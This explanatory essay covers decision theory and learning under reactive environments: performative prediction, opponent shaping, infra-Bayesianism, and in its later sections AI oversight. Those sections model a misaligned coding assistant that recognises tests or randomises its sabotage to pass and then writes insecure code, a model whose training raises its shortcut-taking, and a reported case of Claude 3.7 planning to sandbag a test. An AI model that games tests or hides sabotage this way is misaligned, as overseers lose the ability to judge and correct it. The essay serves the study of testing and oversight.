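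Filter 1 is the better choice, since its error rate in use is 20% and filter 2's is 25%. But if the provider uses filter 1 and tests filter 2 on the emails it has received, filter 2's error rate seems to be only 5%. After switching, the provider gets an error rate of 25%, and filter 1's now seems to be 90%, so the provider never switches back. Filter 1 seems this bad because three quarters of the emails are legitimate ones that it would narrowly block. Their senders make the small change needed to pass filter 1 only when that filter is in use.

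If the provider uses filter 1 for a share x of the time, its external regret is 0.15x per email and its policy regret is 0.05(1 − x). It can't bring both to zero. (When followers respond at once to the leader's current choice, as here, Chen and colleagues use the name "Stackelberg regret" for the second measure.)

The provider can avoid the trap by recording how each filter performs while in use. This takes a long time when there are many possible filters, so Chen and colleagues use what they know about the senders. If a sender can change an email by at most a distance δ, the original lies within δ of the email received, and any other version the sender might have sent lies within 2δ. A filter that gives the same verdict to every email in that range would have given it however the sender responded, so the provider can score that filter without trying it.

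### Learning the value of each action

Many reinforcement learning programs keep an estimate Q(a) of what each action is worth. In a problem with one state, a program that takes action a and receives reward r updates its estimate by

Q(a) ← (1 − α) Q(a) + α r,

where α sets the weight of the newest reward. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with a small probability ε it tries another. A softmax agent gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/β). Lowering β, the "temperature", makes it favour the best-looking action more strongly.

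Bell and colleagues prove that if an agent of this kind settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable. They assume that the agent eventually takes only the actions with the highest estimates, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. Suppose the agent is close to settling on one-boxing and one-boxes 99% of the time. With their payoffs, one-boxing then yields 9.9 on average and two-boxing yields 14.9. The agent learns this by occasionally two-boxing, so it starts to two-box more often. It can settle only on always two-boxing, which yields 5. The programs learn q_π, the payoff of each action under the current policy, so they miss how the environment reacts when that policy changes, as the driverless car company's experiment did.

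If an agent stops exploring, the policy it settles on only has to be weakly ratifiable, and every deterministic policy is. Such an agent could settle on one-boxing if it happened to find an empty box the few times it tried two-boxing. It would get there by luck rather than by learning, and it could equally settle on always staying in Damascus. It could never settle on the best policy in the example with the fine for an uneven split, because that policy isn't even weakly ratifiable.

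Some agents never settle. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, but an ε-greedy agent always strongly favours one city. Death goes there, the agent's estimate of that city's value falls, and the agent changes its mind. It may spend half its days in each city and still die almost every time, because Death knows which city it favours on any given day. Bell and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent becomes nearly deterministic but keeps taking several actions with stable long-run frequencies, those actions must be equally good when each is played all the time, as the two cities are here.

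Softmax agents do better. In one simulation, an agent that goes to Aleppo gets 5 instead of 0 if Death is there. The best policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, which gives an average payoff of 6.67. It is also the only ratifiable policy. The agents reliably found it when the temperature fell slowly enough, but many failed to when it fell too quickly.

Slow cooling isn't always enough. Bell and colleagues construct a "Repellor Problem" with three actions, in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with probability 1/3. The expected reward of action i is

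π(aᵢ₊₁) + 4 × 13³ × π(aᵢ) × (π(a₁) − ¼)(π(a₂) − ¼)(π(a₃) − ¼),

where action 1 follows action 3, and the second term counts only if every probability is at least 1/4. Suppose the agent drifts slightly, to 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. The three actions then pay about 2.05, 2.00 and 2.01. The one it already favours looks best, so it favours that one even more. Bell and colleagues prove that agents of a type that includes slowly cooling softmax agents almost surely never settle down here. This is expensive, because by the formula an even mixture is also the best policy, worth about 2.03. Once any probability falls below 1/4, the agent averages at most 1/3.

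A more natural example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy as the agent, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −10. Always playing rock would be worth 0, since every round would be a draw, but the agent learns that paper would win. In simulations, ε-greedy agents moved from one action to another in ever longer cycles, and softmax agents didn't settle on a policy either. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither type converges in this game.

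These failures come from assigning values to actions. An agent can instead assign values to whole policies, by following each for a while and recording the average reward. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such an agent ends up with the best of the policies it considers. The car company could run each driving style across a whole city until other drivers had adjusted. But each trial might take months, while the company can learn a lot about individual actions from one day of driving.

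### Retraining on data the model has changed

Companies face a similar problem when they retrain a predictive model on data that the model has influenced. A bank that thinks a borrower is risky charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. Let L(θ, φ) be the average error of model φ on the data that appear while model θ is in use. A model θ is

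- performatively stable if L(θ, θ) ≤ L(θ, φ) for every φ,
- performatively optimal if L(θ, θ) ≤ L(φ, φ) for every φ.

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. Stable models correspond to ratifiable policies, and optimal models to optimal policies.

A lender with invented numbers illustrates one of their examples. Half the borrowers are risky and half are safe. The lender predicts default with probability 0.5 + θ for the risky and 0.5 − θ for the safe. Interest rates follow the predictions and affect who defaults, so the true probabilities are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ. If the lender starts at θ = 0 and keeps retraining, θ goes to 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and on towards 0.25. At θ = 0.25, the lender correctly predicts that 75% of risky borrowers will default, and its mean squared error is 0.1875.

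The optimal model has θ = 1/3 and an error of 0.1833. It predicts that 83% of risky borrowers will default, but only 77% do. Exaggerating the difference between the groups pushes more risky borrowers into default and helps more safe ones to repay, which makes outcomes easier to predict. The stable model's predictions match the default rates that result from using it, and many people would prefer it. "Optimal" here refers only to the lender's measure of error.

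In this example, each round of retraining removes four fifths of the remaining distance to the stable point. More generally, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the error function is smooth and sufficiently curved. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models lie close together. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) emphasise in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two can be far apart when these conditions fail. Retraining may also never settle. Suppose a model predicts a single number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if θ is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Retraining on the latest data then alternates between predicting 0, when the outcome is 1, and predicting 1, when the outcome is 0.

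Sudden jumps like this occur in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, mention schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off. In Wisconsin, the graduation rate jumps at the cut-off. Farina and Perdomo prove that any no-regret algorithm still leads to stability, however the data respond, if a random mixture of models can count as stable. In the alternating example, a model that predicts the average of all outcomes so far goes from 0 to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, approaching 1/2. A mixture of these predictions is nearly stable, although no single stable model exists.

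The theorem eases the worry about runaway feedback, but it guarantees only stability. A mixture is stable if no fixed model would have done better on the same data, which is the same as having low external regret. The spam provider that always uses filter 2 has a stable model but makes more mistakes than it needs to.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends these ideas to agents that act over time, where a policy can change both the rewards and which states follow. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) shows that a stable policy can fall short of the optimal one by a fixed amount. It also gives the first method that reaches the optimal policy in polynomial time under certain conditions. The method estimates how the total value changes with the policy, including the effect of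 the environment's reaction.

When states change, even stability becomes harder to reach. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes two tests for a mixture of policies. The local test weights each state by how often the current policies visit it, and a learning algorithm can always pass this test in the long run. A mixture passes the global test if no other policy would do better in the environments that the current policies produce, and Mandal gives an example in which every mixture fails by a clear margin. A mixture can pass the local test even when a better policy exists, if that policy's advantage lies in states the current ones rarely reach.

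### Playing against a learner

So far the environment has reacted by a fixed rule. If the opponent is also learning, the conflict between the two kinds of regret seems to disappear. The 2018 paper on policy regret proves that if both players use stable no-regret algorithms, both also have low policy regret. An algorithm is stable if a player's last few observations hardly change what he does next, which is true of most standard algorithms.

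This is less encouraging than it sounds, because the paper's definition covers only what would have happened if the player had changed her last m actions, and a stable opponent barely reacts in that time. In Conitzer's game, two such learners end up at Up and Left, and the row player gets 2. Changing her last few actions to Down would have gained her nothing. But if she had played Down from the beginning, her opponent would have learned to play Right, and she would have averaged nearly 3.

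Deng and colleagues show how she can get almost her full commitment value of 3.5. She plays Down with probability 0.55 in every round. Her opponent then loses 0.1 on average each time he plays Left instead of Right. If his total regret over a million rounds is at most 1,000, he can play Left in no more than about 10,000 of them, so she averages at least 3.43. The argument works for any no-regret algorithm he might use, provided that none of his actions is weakly dominated.

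She can sometimes do better still by changing her policy along the way. Here is a version of Deng and colleagues' example, with her payoffs first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Her commitment value is 0, because to gain from Right she would have to play Bottom more than half the time, and then he would prefer Middle. Suppose he always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far, starting with Left. She plays Top for 50 rounds, which brings Left's total to 5 and Middle's to −50. Then she plays Bottom for 50 rounds. After five of them, Left's total has fallen to 0 and he switches to Right, whose total has been 0 throughout. Middle would now give him 1 a round, but its total doesn't return to 0 until the end of the game. She gets 2 in each of the last 45 rounds, an average of 0.9 over the whole game.

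He has no external regret, because no fixed action would have given him more than his total of 0. But in the 45 rounds when he played Right, Middle would have earned him 45. Swap regret detects this because it compares each action a player used with the alternatives over just the rounds in which the player used it.

Against an opponent with no swap regret, she can't beat her commitment value. Each reply he gives must be a best response to her average policy over the rounds in which he gives it, so she earns no more in those rounds than she would by committing to that average policy. An opponent with only two actions is equally safe with any no-regret algorithm, because with two actions low external regret implies low swap regret.

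Avoiding swap regret protects a player from this kind of manipulation, but it may not be her best policy. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli's *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that if two players both avoid swap regret in almost any game without a pure equilibrium, at least one of them would do much better by switching to her best commitment.

To do that, she needs to know the best commitment, which depends on his payoffs. The same paper shows that she can find it by testing policies and watching how he responds, but this can take exponentially long. A learner who weighs all past rounds equally responds to a new policy only once its rounds outweigh the earlier ones. If each test has to last twice as long as the previous one, the twentieth takes over 500,000 times as long as the first. Learners who adapt quickly to recent rounds are much easier to study and therefore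 to lead.

Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, find that no method is sure to work if she doesn't know his payoffs and knows only that he will have low regret by the end of a fixed number of rounds. They construct two games that look the same to her because her payoffs are the same in both. Whatever method she uses, there is a no-regret opponent against whom it succeeds in one game and falls short by a fixed amount per round in the other. Zhang and colleagues describe the 2023 work as covering narrower classes of learners, such as those whose regret stays low throughout, so the two results needn't conflict.

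She can steer him if she knows more about how he learns. One solved case is an opponent with two actions who always shifts towards the better one. In Conitzer's game, she could play Down with probability 0.4, see him move towards Left, then try 0.6 and see him move towards Right. She can locate the switching point to within 0.001 in about ten tests by repeatedly halving the interval. She then commits to a policy slightly on the favourable side of that point.

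### Learning to shape the other side's learning

A learning algorithm can also take the opponent's learning into account directly. This is known as opponent shaping. In Conitzer's game, let d be the probability of Down and r the probability of Right. The leader's payoff is 2 − d + 2r, so an ordinary learner sees that raising d costs her 1 per unit and lowers it. The follower's payoff rises with r at the rate 2d − 1. If he learns by taking small steps in whichever direction improves his payoff, his next step changes r by η(2d − 1), where η is his step size. A leader who anticipates this step maximises

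2 − d + 2[r + η(2d − 1)],

which changes with d at the rate −1 + 4η. The −1 is the direct effect of her action, and the 4η is the effect of her policy on what he learns. She should play Down more often if η is above 1/4, or if she looks far enough ahead for several smaller steps to add up to that.

Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known algorithm of this type in 2018. Two ordinary reinforcement learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma nearly always end up defecting, but two learners using this algorithm learned to play something like tit-for-tat. The method took a lot of computation, and in its basic form an agent needed to know the parameters of its opponent's policy. In 2024, Juan Duque and colleagues published a simpler method, which makes an agent more inclined to help the other player if their history has been good for the agent, and less inclined otherwise. In a game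 where players harvest apples from shared bushes, five agents trained this way kept more bushes alive than ordinary learners, even when two exploiters played alongside them. The agents still had to estimate what the other players wanted.

More recent work suggests that shaping can arise without a special algorithm. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) trained sequence models, the type of network behind language models, against a varied set of partners. The models learned to identify what kind of partner they had and respond well within a single episode, with no change to their weights. A partner could extort them by exploiting this adaptation. But when both players could adapt, each had a reason to shape the other, and they learned to cooperate.

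This cooperation depends on each side being able to influence the other. In 2020, Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan trained programs to steer a simulated human learner, then tested them on real people. In a trust game, a program trained to maximise its own earnings learned to build up people's trust and then betray it. A program trained for fairness used the same kind of influence to make the results more equal.

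## Does worst-case reasoning do better than a Bayesian prior?

If a Bayesian's prior leaves out what is really happening, more evidence may not help. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025), an agent predicts coin tosses. It assumes that the coin has a fixed bias and that every bias is equally likely, so after h heads in n tosses, it gives the next head a probability of

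(h + 1) / (n + 2).

In fact, the tosses come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After 127 tosses the agent has seen 85 heads, so it gives heads a probability of 2/3. The next 128 tosses are all tails, and it considers heads more likely for the first 43 of them. By the end of that run it gives tails a probability of 2/3, just before 256 heads in a row. Meanwhile it becomes more and more certain of its estimate of the bias.

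A richer prior could include doubling runs, but including someone who is modelling the agent is harder. Gelb argues that if Omega has a perfect model of a man called Bob, Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because it would contain a perfect model of Bob himself. A commenter objects that a learner can sometimes tell very complex hypotheses apart with one well-chosen test, without simulating any of them. The reply is that such cases are contrived, and that no list of hypotheses anyone could write down and learn from would include an exact description of the real world. Reflective oracles avoid the problem in theory, but a computer can only approximate them.

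Gelb illustrates the danger with a bet. Omega has two yes-no questions, and the answer to each is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega asks Bob one of them. He can answer or refuse, and he wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong. Bob assumes that his answer has no connection with the truth, so he expects to gain 5 cents by answering. But Omega knows the answers, can predict Bob's, and asks a question he will get wrong if there is one. Bob would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so his average result is

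¼ × 1.10 − ¾ × 1 = −$0.475.

Another player, Ingrid, assigns no probabilities to the ways Omega might choose the question. She judges each policy by its worst result and refuses to bet.

Bob could have avoided this loss without giving up Bayesianism. He would have refused too if he had assigned a probability above about 9.5% to Omega choosing questions in this way. Ingrid's advantage is that she doesn't need to assign that probability. If Omega can't foresee a coin toss, both players should answer at random, which gains 5 cents on average whichever question Omega asks.

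### Updating a set of probabilities

Ingrid's uncertainty about Omega is Knightian, meaning she assigns no probabilities to the possibilities. Knightian uncertainty is usually represented by a set of probability distributions. The maximin rule values each policy at its lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set and chooses the policy with the highest such value.

This rule causes problems when the agent learns something. Grünwald and Halpern (2014) give an example in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, adapted here to weather. A woman knows that the probability of rain tomorrow is 2/3, and she has to predict whether it will rain. First she will see an instrument that reads 0 or 1, but she doesn't know how its readings relate to rain. Her set contains every distribution that gives rain a probability of 2/3. The best plan is to predict rain whatever the instrument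 reads, which is right two thirds of the time under every distribution in the set.

The obvious way to update, applying Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, is not dynamically consistent. Suppose the instrument reads 0. Under some of the distributions this means certain rain, and under others it means certain dry weather, so the probability of rain could now be anything from 0 to 1. The maximin choice is then to toss a coin, which is right only half the time. The same happens if the instrument reads 1, so she knows in advance that she will abandon her plan whatever she sees.

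The two readings can't both mean dry weather, since it rains two thirds of the time. But she treats each reading separately, so she guards against one distribution after a 0 and a different one after a 1.

Grünwald and Halpern explain the conflict by imagining two games against a bookie who wins whatever the agent loses. In the first, the bookie picks a distribution from the set before anyone sees the reading, and always predicting rain is the equilibrium policy. In the second, the bookie sees the reading before he picks, so he can choose a distribution that is bad for the agent whichever reading comes up. Tossing a coin is then right, both before and after the reading. The reading gives the agent information, but in the second game it helps the bookie more. On this view neither policy is irrational, and the agent has to work out which game she is playing.

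Most real situations involve no bookie, as Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge. The first game seems the better model for the weather instrument, because the way the instrument works doesn't change after it gives a reading. An opponent who can choose his response after seeing the same evidence is more like the bookie in the second game.

The two games give the same answer if the set is "rectangular" and every distribution in it gives each reading a positive probability. A set is rectangular if combining one member's probabilities for the readings with the probability of rain after each reading from any member always gives a distribution in the set. An agent could make her set rectangular by adding the missing combinations. Here the set would then contain every possible distribution, so it would no longer reflect the one thing she knew, that rain has a probability of 2/3.

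### Carrying over the other branch

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, keeps the original set and changes the way the agent updates it. As Aryal and colleagues set it out, each member of the set is a pair (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor and b is a fixed amount of value. If f gives the payoff of each possible history, the pair values it at

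λ E_μ[f] + b,

and the lowest such value in the set is called the lower expectation. The agent chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation. At the start, λ is 1 and b is 0. After an observation, the pair becomes

(λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)),

where L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest, and g is the payoff under the agent's plan. The agent keeps the part of μ that fits, without scaling it back up to 1. It then adds to b the value it would have expected from the branches it has now ruled out. A final rescaling applies to the whole set and doesn't change how the agent ranks its options.

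In the weather example, let a correct prediction be worth 1. The plan was to predict rain after either reading, and the instrument has read 0. These are the values under the two most extreme distributions:

| When the instrument reads 0 | b | Value of predicting rain | Value of predicting dry weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly when it will be dry | 2/3 | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 |
| Exactly when it will rain | 0 | 2/3 + 0 = 2/3 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

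In the first row, a reading of 1 would have meant rain. The plan would have been right in that branch, which has probability 2/3, so b is 2/3. In the second row, the plan would have been wrong after a 1, so b is 0. Predicting rain is worth at least 2/3, while predicting dry weather could be worth 0. If she predicts rain with probability p, the worst-case value over the whole set is 2p/3, so she should always predict rain, as she had planned.

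A Bayesian with a single distribution can ignore b, because it adds the same amount to the value of every action. When the agent has a set of distributions, b differs between them, so it affects which one is the worst case. The drawback is that the agent's beliefs can no longer be separated from its goals, because to calculate b it has to know what it wants and what it would have done in the branches that didn't happen.

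The agent can still use ordinary probabilities where it has them. If it gives probability wᵢ to hypothesis i, and each hypothesis is a set, the value of a policy is the sum of wᵢ times its lower expectation under hypothesis i. A hypothesis on which every action is equally disastrous, such as an unavoidable meteor strike, lowers all the values equally, so it doesn't affect the choice.

### Making wrong predictions harmless

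The theory represents Newcomb's problem as a set of environments, one for each policy the predictor might have foreseen. If the agent acts against the prediction, the theory assigns the best possible outcome, so the worst case never involves a wrong prediction. With Bell and colleagues' payoffs, one-boxing guarantees 10 and two-boxing only 5, so the agent one-boxes. According to the overview *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the theory also gives the best policy in counterfactual mugging and in the blackmail case with the termites.

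Worst-case reasoning can fail when both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone when she sees it full. If it expects her to take both, it leaves the box empty, and she never gets the chance to prove the prediction wrong. This case stays in the set of possibilities she considers, so being willing to one-box doesn't raise her guaranteed payoff.

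A condition called pseudocausality excludes such cases. Roughly, it requires every inferior policy to differ from the best one in at least one situation that can arise under the inferior policy. If the agent repeatedly faces a problem that meets this condition, and later rounds count almost as much as earlier ones, a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the problem. A small chance that the predictor fills the box by mistake is enough to fix the transparent version in the long run, because the agent will sometimes see a full box and can then act against the prediction.

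To learn a good policy from experience, the agent must also be able to recover from its mistakes. The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concludes that the general guarantees proved so far are "pretty weak".

### The 2026 experiments

Aryal and colleagues wrote the first program that implements an infra-Bayesian learner, for problems with a single state. When they gave it only one distribution, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian learner in four test environments.

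In the first test of Knightian uncertainty, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms that each give a reward of 1 or 0. An unknown process resets the chances of a reward each round, keeping arm 1's between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 and falls short of the better arm by at most 0.3 a round. The Bayesian agents were each certain of one extreme combination of chances, and one that always picks arm 1 can fall short by 0.5 a round.

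Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pick arm 2, so the advantage depends on the prior chosen for comparison. Maximin also doesn't give the lowest worst-case regret here. An agent that picked arm 1 at random 37.5% of the time would have an average regret of at most about 0.19 a round, if the process couldn't predict its choices.

In another test, the agent has more to learn. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm pays more, but none to whether the world is risky. Greedy Bayesians choose the arm with the highest expected payoff, and the other Bayesians use Thompson sampling. The table shows total regret at the end of a run.

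| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of risky | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
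| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior when most worlds are risky, and it avoids the huge losses of a greedy Bayesian with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds are safe, its median regret is about 100 times the greedy Bayesian's.

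The Bayesian agents' prior was far from the truth. The regret figures imply that each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to regret on average, while avoiding the better arm in a safe world adds only 0.4. A Bayesian agent that knows which arm gives more reward should therefore avoid that arm if it puts the probability of a trap above 4%. A prior of 10% would have made it as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent, even though the true probability was 99%.

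This test also doesn't match the original motive for the theory, because even the misinformed Bayesians gave risky worlds some probability, and the infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses included the true world in every test. A harder and more relevant test would exclude the true world from both agents' hypotheses.

For Newcomb's problem, Aryal and colleagues put $1 in the transparent box and $10 in the opaque box if the predictor expects one-boxing. If the predictor's accuracy is α and the agent one-boxes with probability p, the average payoff is

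V = 10[(2α − 1)p + 1 − α] + (1 − p),

which rises with p if α is above 0.55. Over 1,000 episodes at each level of accuracy, the agent one-boxed above this threshold and two-boxed below it. It also found the best policies in Death in Damascus and a coordination game. But the programmers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. With no Knightian uncertainty left, it had no worst case to consider either. An ordinary Bayesian who compares policies by this formula makes the same choices.

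The results show that the method can be programmed and that it protects against one kind of bad prior, but not yet that it copes better with the complicated worlds that motivated it. The program handles only small sets of hypotheses, and Aryal and colleagues note that its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### What the worst case costs

The most common complaint about maximin is that it makes an agent turn down good odds to guard against unlikely disasters, as the agent did in the mostly safe worlds. Defenders answer that only worst-case reasoning guarantees the agent at least the value it calculated, provided the truth is somewhere in the set. Grünwald and Halpern add that maximin is often less pessimistic than it sounds, because it often agrees with a Bayesian whose prior is as even as the known facts allow. In the Monty Hall problem, for example, a game-show host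 opens a door with no prize behind it and offers the contestant a switch. Maximin recommends switching, as the usual advice does, without assuming anything about how the host chooses between two empty doors.

The guarantee depends on the set, which someone has to choose. Grünwald and Halpern point out that some boundaries are natural, such as the rule that the Monty Hall host never opens the door with the prize. Others are as arbitrary as any prior. In the first two-armed test, raising the lower limit for arm 1 from 0.3 to 0.41 would make the maximin agent switch permanently to arm 1. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would stay with arm 2 because it would still have the higher average.

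The choice of set matters just as much when others respond to a policy. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma against a player who learns the agent's policy before choosing, her probabilities favoured cooperating. If she uses maximin over the same three possibilities (he cooperates either way, defects either way or matches her), she defects, because cooperating could get her 0 and defecting gets her at least 1. If she can rule out the player who always defects, she cooperates, because cooperating guarantees her 3 and defecting could get her only 1. With maximin, she doesn't have to estimate how likely that player is, but her decision depends entirely on whether she considers him possible.

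## What follows when overseers and trainers react to an AI's policy?

An overseer can rarely rule out that an AI system would misbehave if nobody were checking. But she may be able to check often enough that the system has nothing to gain by misbehaving. The classical model of this problem is the inspection game, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and an inspector decides whether to check. The first player gains 1 from a violation if the inspector misses it and loses 4 if she catches it. The inspector loses 1 by checking, but avoids a loss of 10 if there is a violation.

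Suppose they choose at the same time. If she inspects with probability i, a violation gains him (1 − i) − 4i = 1 − 5i on average. If he violates with probability v, she loses 1 by inspecting and 10v on average by not inspecting. In the only equilibrium, both are indifferent between their options, so she inspects 20% of the time, he violates 10% of the time, and she loses 1 on average.

If she can commit to a rate that he can see, she should inspect just over 20% of the time. He then never violates, and she loses only about 0.2. She inspects barely more often than before, so almost all of the gain comes from the change in his behaviour. Like many commitments, her policy isn't ratifiable. Since he never violates, she would save 1 by skipping any given inspection.

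If he can't observe her inspection rate, the plan fails because he expects her to give in to this temptation and inspect less. The equilibrium is then the same as in the simultaneous game. Inspecting more in secret doesn't help her, because as long as he violates 10% of the time, her expected loss is 1 however often she inspects. If he wrongly believes that she inspects only 15% of the time, he always violates, and she loses 8.11 on average if she actually inspects 21% of the time.

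An AI system that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones can't learn the inspection rate from experience, as a person who faces many inspections can. It has to estimate the rate from its training or from what it reads during the task. To deter such a system, an overseer has to make her policy known to it as well as carry it out.

### Outputs, tests and training

The AI and its overseer react to each other's policies. The overseer can respond to single outputs or to an estimate of the AI's policy based on tests, or she can change the policy through training.

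A filter that blocks any code containing a known security flaw responds only to the output, so an ordinary Markov decision process can represent it. But a reviewer who wonders whether an odd-looking change is sabotage has to consider how often the system would write such a change for innocent reasons. Like a poker player facing a bet, the reviewer responds to what he believes about the whole policy.

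A developer deciding whether to release a system is judging its whole policy, because her decision covers everything the system will do in use. But if she sees only its test answers, she must treat two systems the same way when they gave the same answers, even if they would behave differently after release. A system that knows when it is being tested can therefore treat her decision as a reaction to its past actions and plan accordingly. If a system can't tell tests from real use, it must choose each action with the same probability in both, so its chance of reaching real use depends on its policy.

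Training changes the policy directly. In the simplest kind of gradient training, the program samples an action, sees the reward, and makes that action more likely in proportion to the reward. With two actions, let p be the probability of the first, and suppose the program stores it as the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)). The average update to the log-odds is

η p(1 − p)(q₁ − q₂),

where η is the step size and q₁ and q₂ are the payoffs of the two actions under the current policy. The update credits the behaviour that the program sampled, and contains no term for how graders will react when p changes.

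Suppose a coding model takes a shortcut with probability p. A shortcut scores 2 more than an honest solution, but the graders know p and add checks that lower the score on every task by 5p. Compared with never taking shortcuts, the model's average score changes by 2p − 5p = −3p. Gradient training still raises p towards 1, because it ignores the effect of p on the checks, and at any given level of checks a shortcut scores 2 more. The same omission leads trial-and-error learners to ratifiable policies. If the developer instead trains several models and keeps the one with the best average score, she will keep one that never takes shortcuts, provided the graders have had time to adjust to each model.

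Gradient training does depend on the policy in another way. When a model earns a reward of 1 for an action, the action's log-odds rise by 0.99η if the model took it with probability 0.01, but by only 0.1η if it took it with probability 0.9. So two models can produce the same outputs and earn the same rewards but change by different amounts.

### Tests that a system might recognise

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that tests will stop being informative unless they take into account systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. A system that only behaves as if it reasoned this way can also make a test uninformative. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, ran software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode.

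In their formal model, a company runs an AI coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 uses only if it never writes insecure code in a test. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it prefers to write insecure code once released. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code on a fixed 1% of tasks, it would almost certainly fail, so passing would cut the probability that the assistant is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000.

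A strategic assistant that can recognise tests will write secure code in all of them and insecure code afterwards. The company then learns nothing from a pass, so the probability stays at 50%.

If the assistant can't tell tests from real use, it must choose a single probability d of writing insecure code. Suppose that writing secure code after release is worth no more to it than not being released at all. Its expected payoff is then

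10,000 d (1 − d)¹⁰⁰⁰,

which is highest at d = 1/1001. It passes 37% of the time, and then writes insecure code about 10 times. By Bayes' rule, an assistant that passes is misaligned with probability 27%. As in Death in Damascus, only randomising gains anything.

Doubling the number of tests halves d, which halves the damage after release to about 5 pieces of insecure code. But a misaligned assistant still passes the tests 37% of the time.

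These figures are sensitive to the assistant's preferences. Let u be the value to it of writing secure code after release, when insecure code is worth 1. Kovařík and colleagues' general formula is

d = 1 − (1000/1001) / (1 − u),

which falls to zero when u is about 0.001. A misaligned assistant that got even a thousandth as much from ordinary work as from sabotage would therefore never risk failing a test, and would do no harm as long as it couldn't recognise one.

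Small clues change the results just as sharply. Suppose that 1% of real tasks contain proof that they are real, and that tests never do. The assistant's best policy is to write insecure code only when it sees such proof. It then passes every test, however many there are, and writes insecure code about 100 times afterwards. In this version of the model, with u = 0, the tests become useless once slightly more than one real task in a thousand contains proof.

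If the assistant can instead recognise tests by clues in them, adding more tests can help. Suppose it can recognise 9,999 tests in 10,000, and real tasks contain no such clues. The assistant does best to write insecure code whenever it sees no sign of a test. A set of 1,000 tests catches it only about 10% of the time, while 5,000 would catch it 39% of the time.

Kovařík and colleagues also consider harm that testers can't recognise. A misaligned assistant then never has a reason to behave well, because such harm is always safer than open sabotage and better for it than honest work. They warn against reading the models as descriptions of reality, and the large effects of tiny changes in u support this warning. The models still show which facts matter, and the most important is probably whether real systems can recognise tests.

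Some AIs can tell, at least sometimes, when they are being tested. In one transcript that Kovařík and colleagues reproduce, Claude 3.7 faced a test in which scoring too well in biology would prevent its release. It planned to give some wrong answers, but then reasoned that this looked like a test of ethical behaviour and submitted the correct ones.

### An agent with two decision theories

So far the score has been given, but in practice an overseer often has to estimate how good an action was. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) shows that the overseer's method of estimating can determine how the agent decides. An approval-directed agent chooses the action for which it expects the highest score from its overseer. The agent may reason causally or evidentially about the score, and the overseer may reason either way about the value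 of the action.

Oesterheld compares two versions of Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. In one version the overseer sees how much money the agent has made. In the other she sees only which boxes it took. The agent's choices are as follows:

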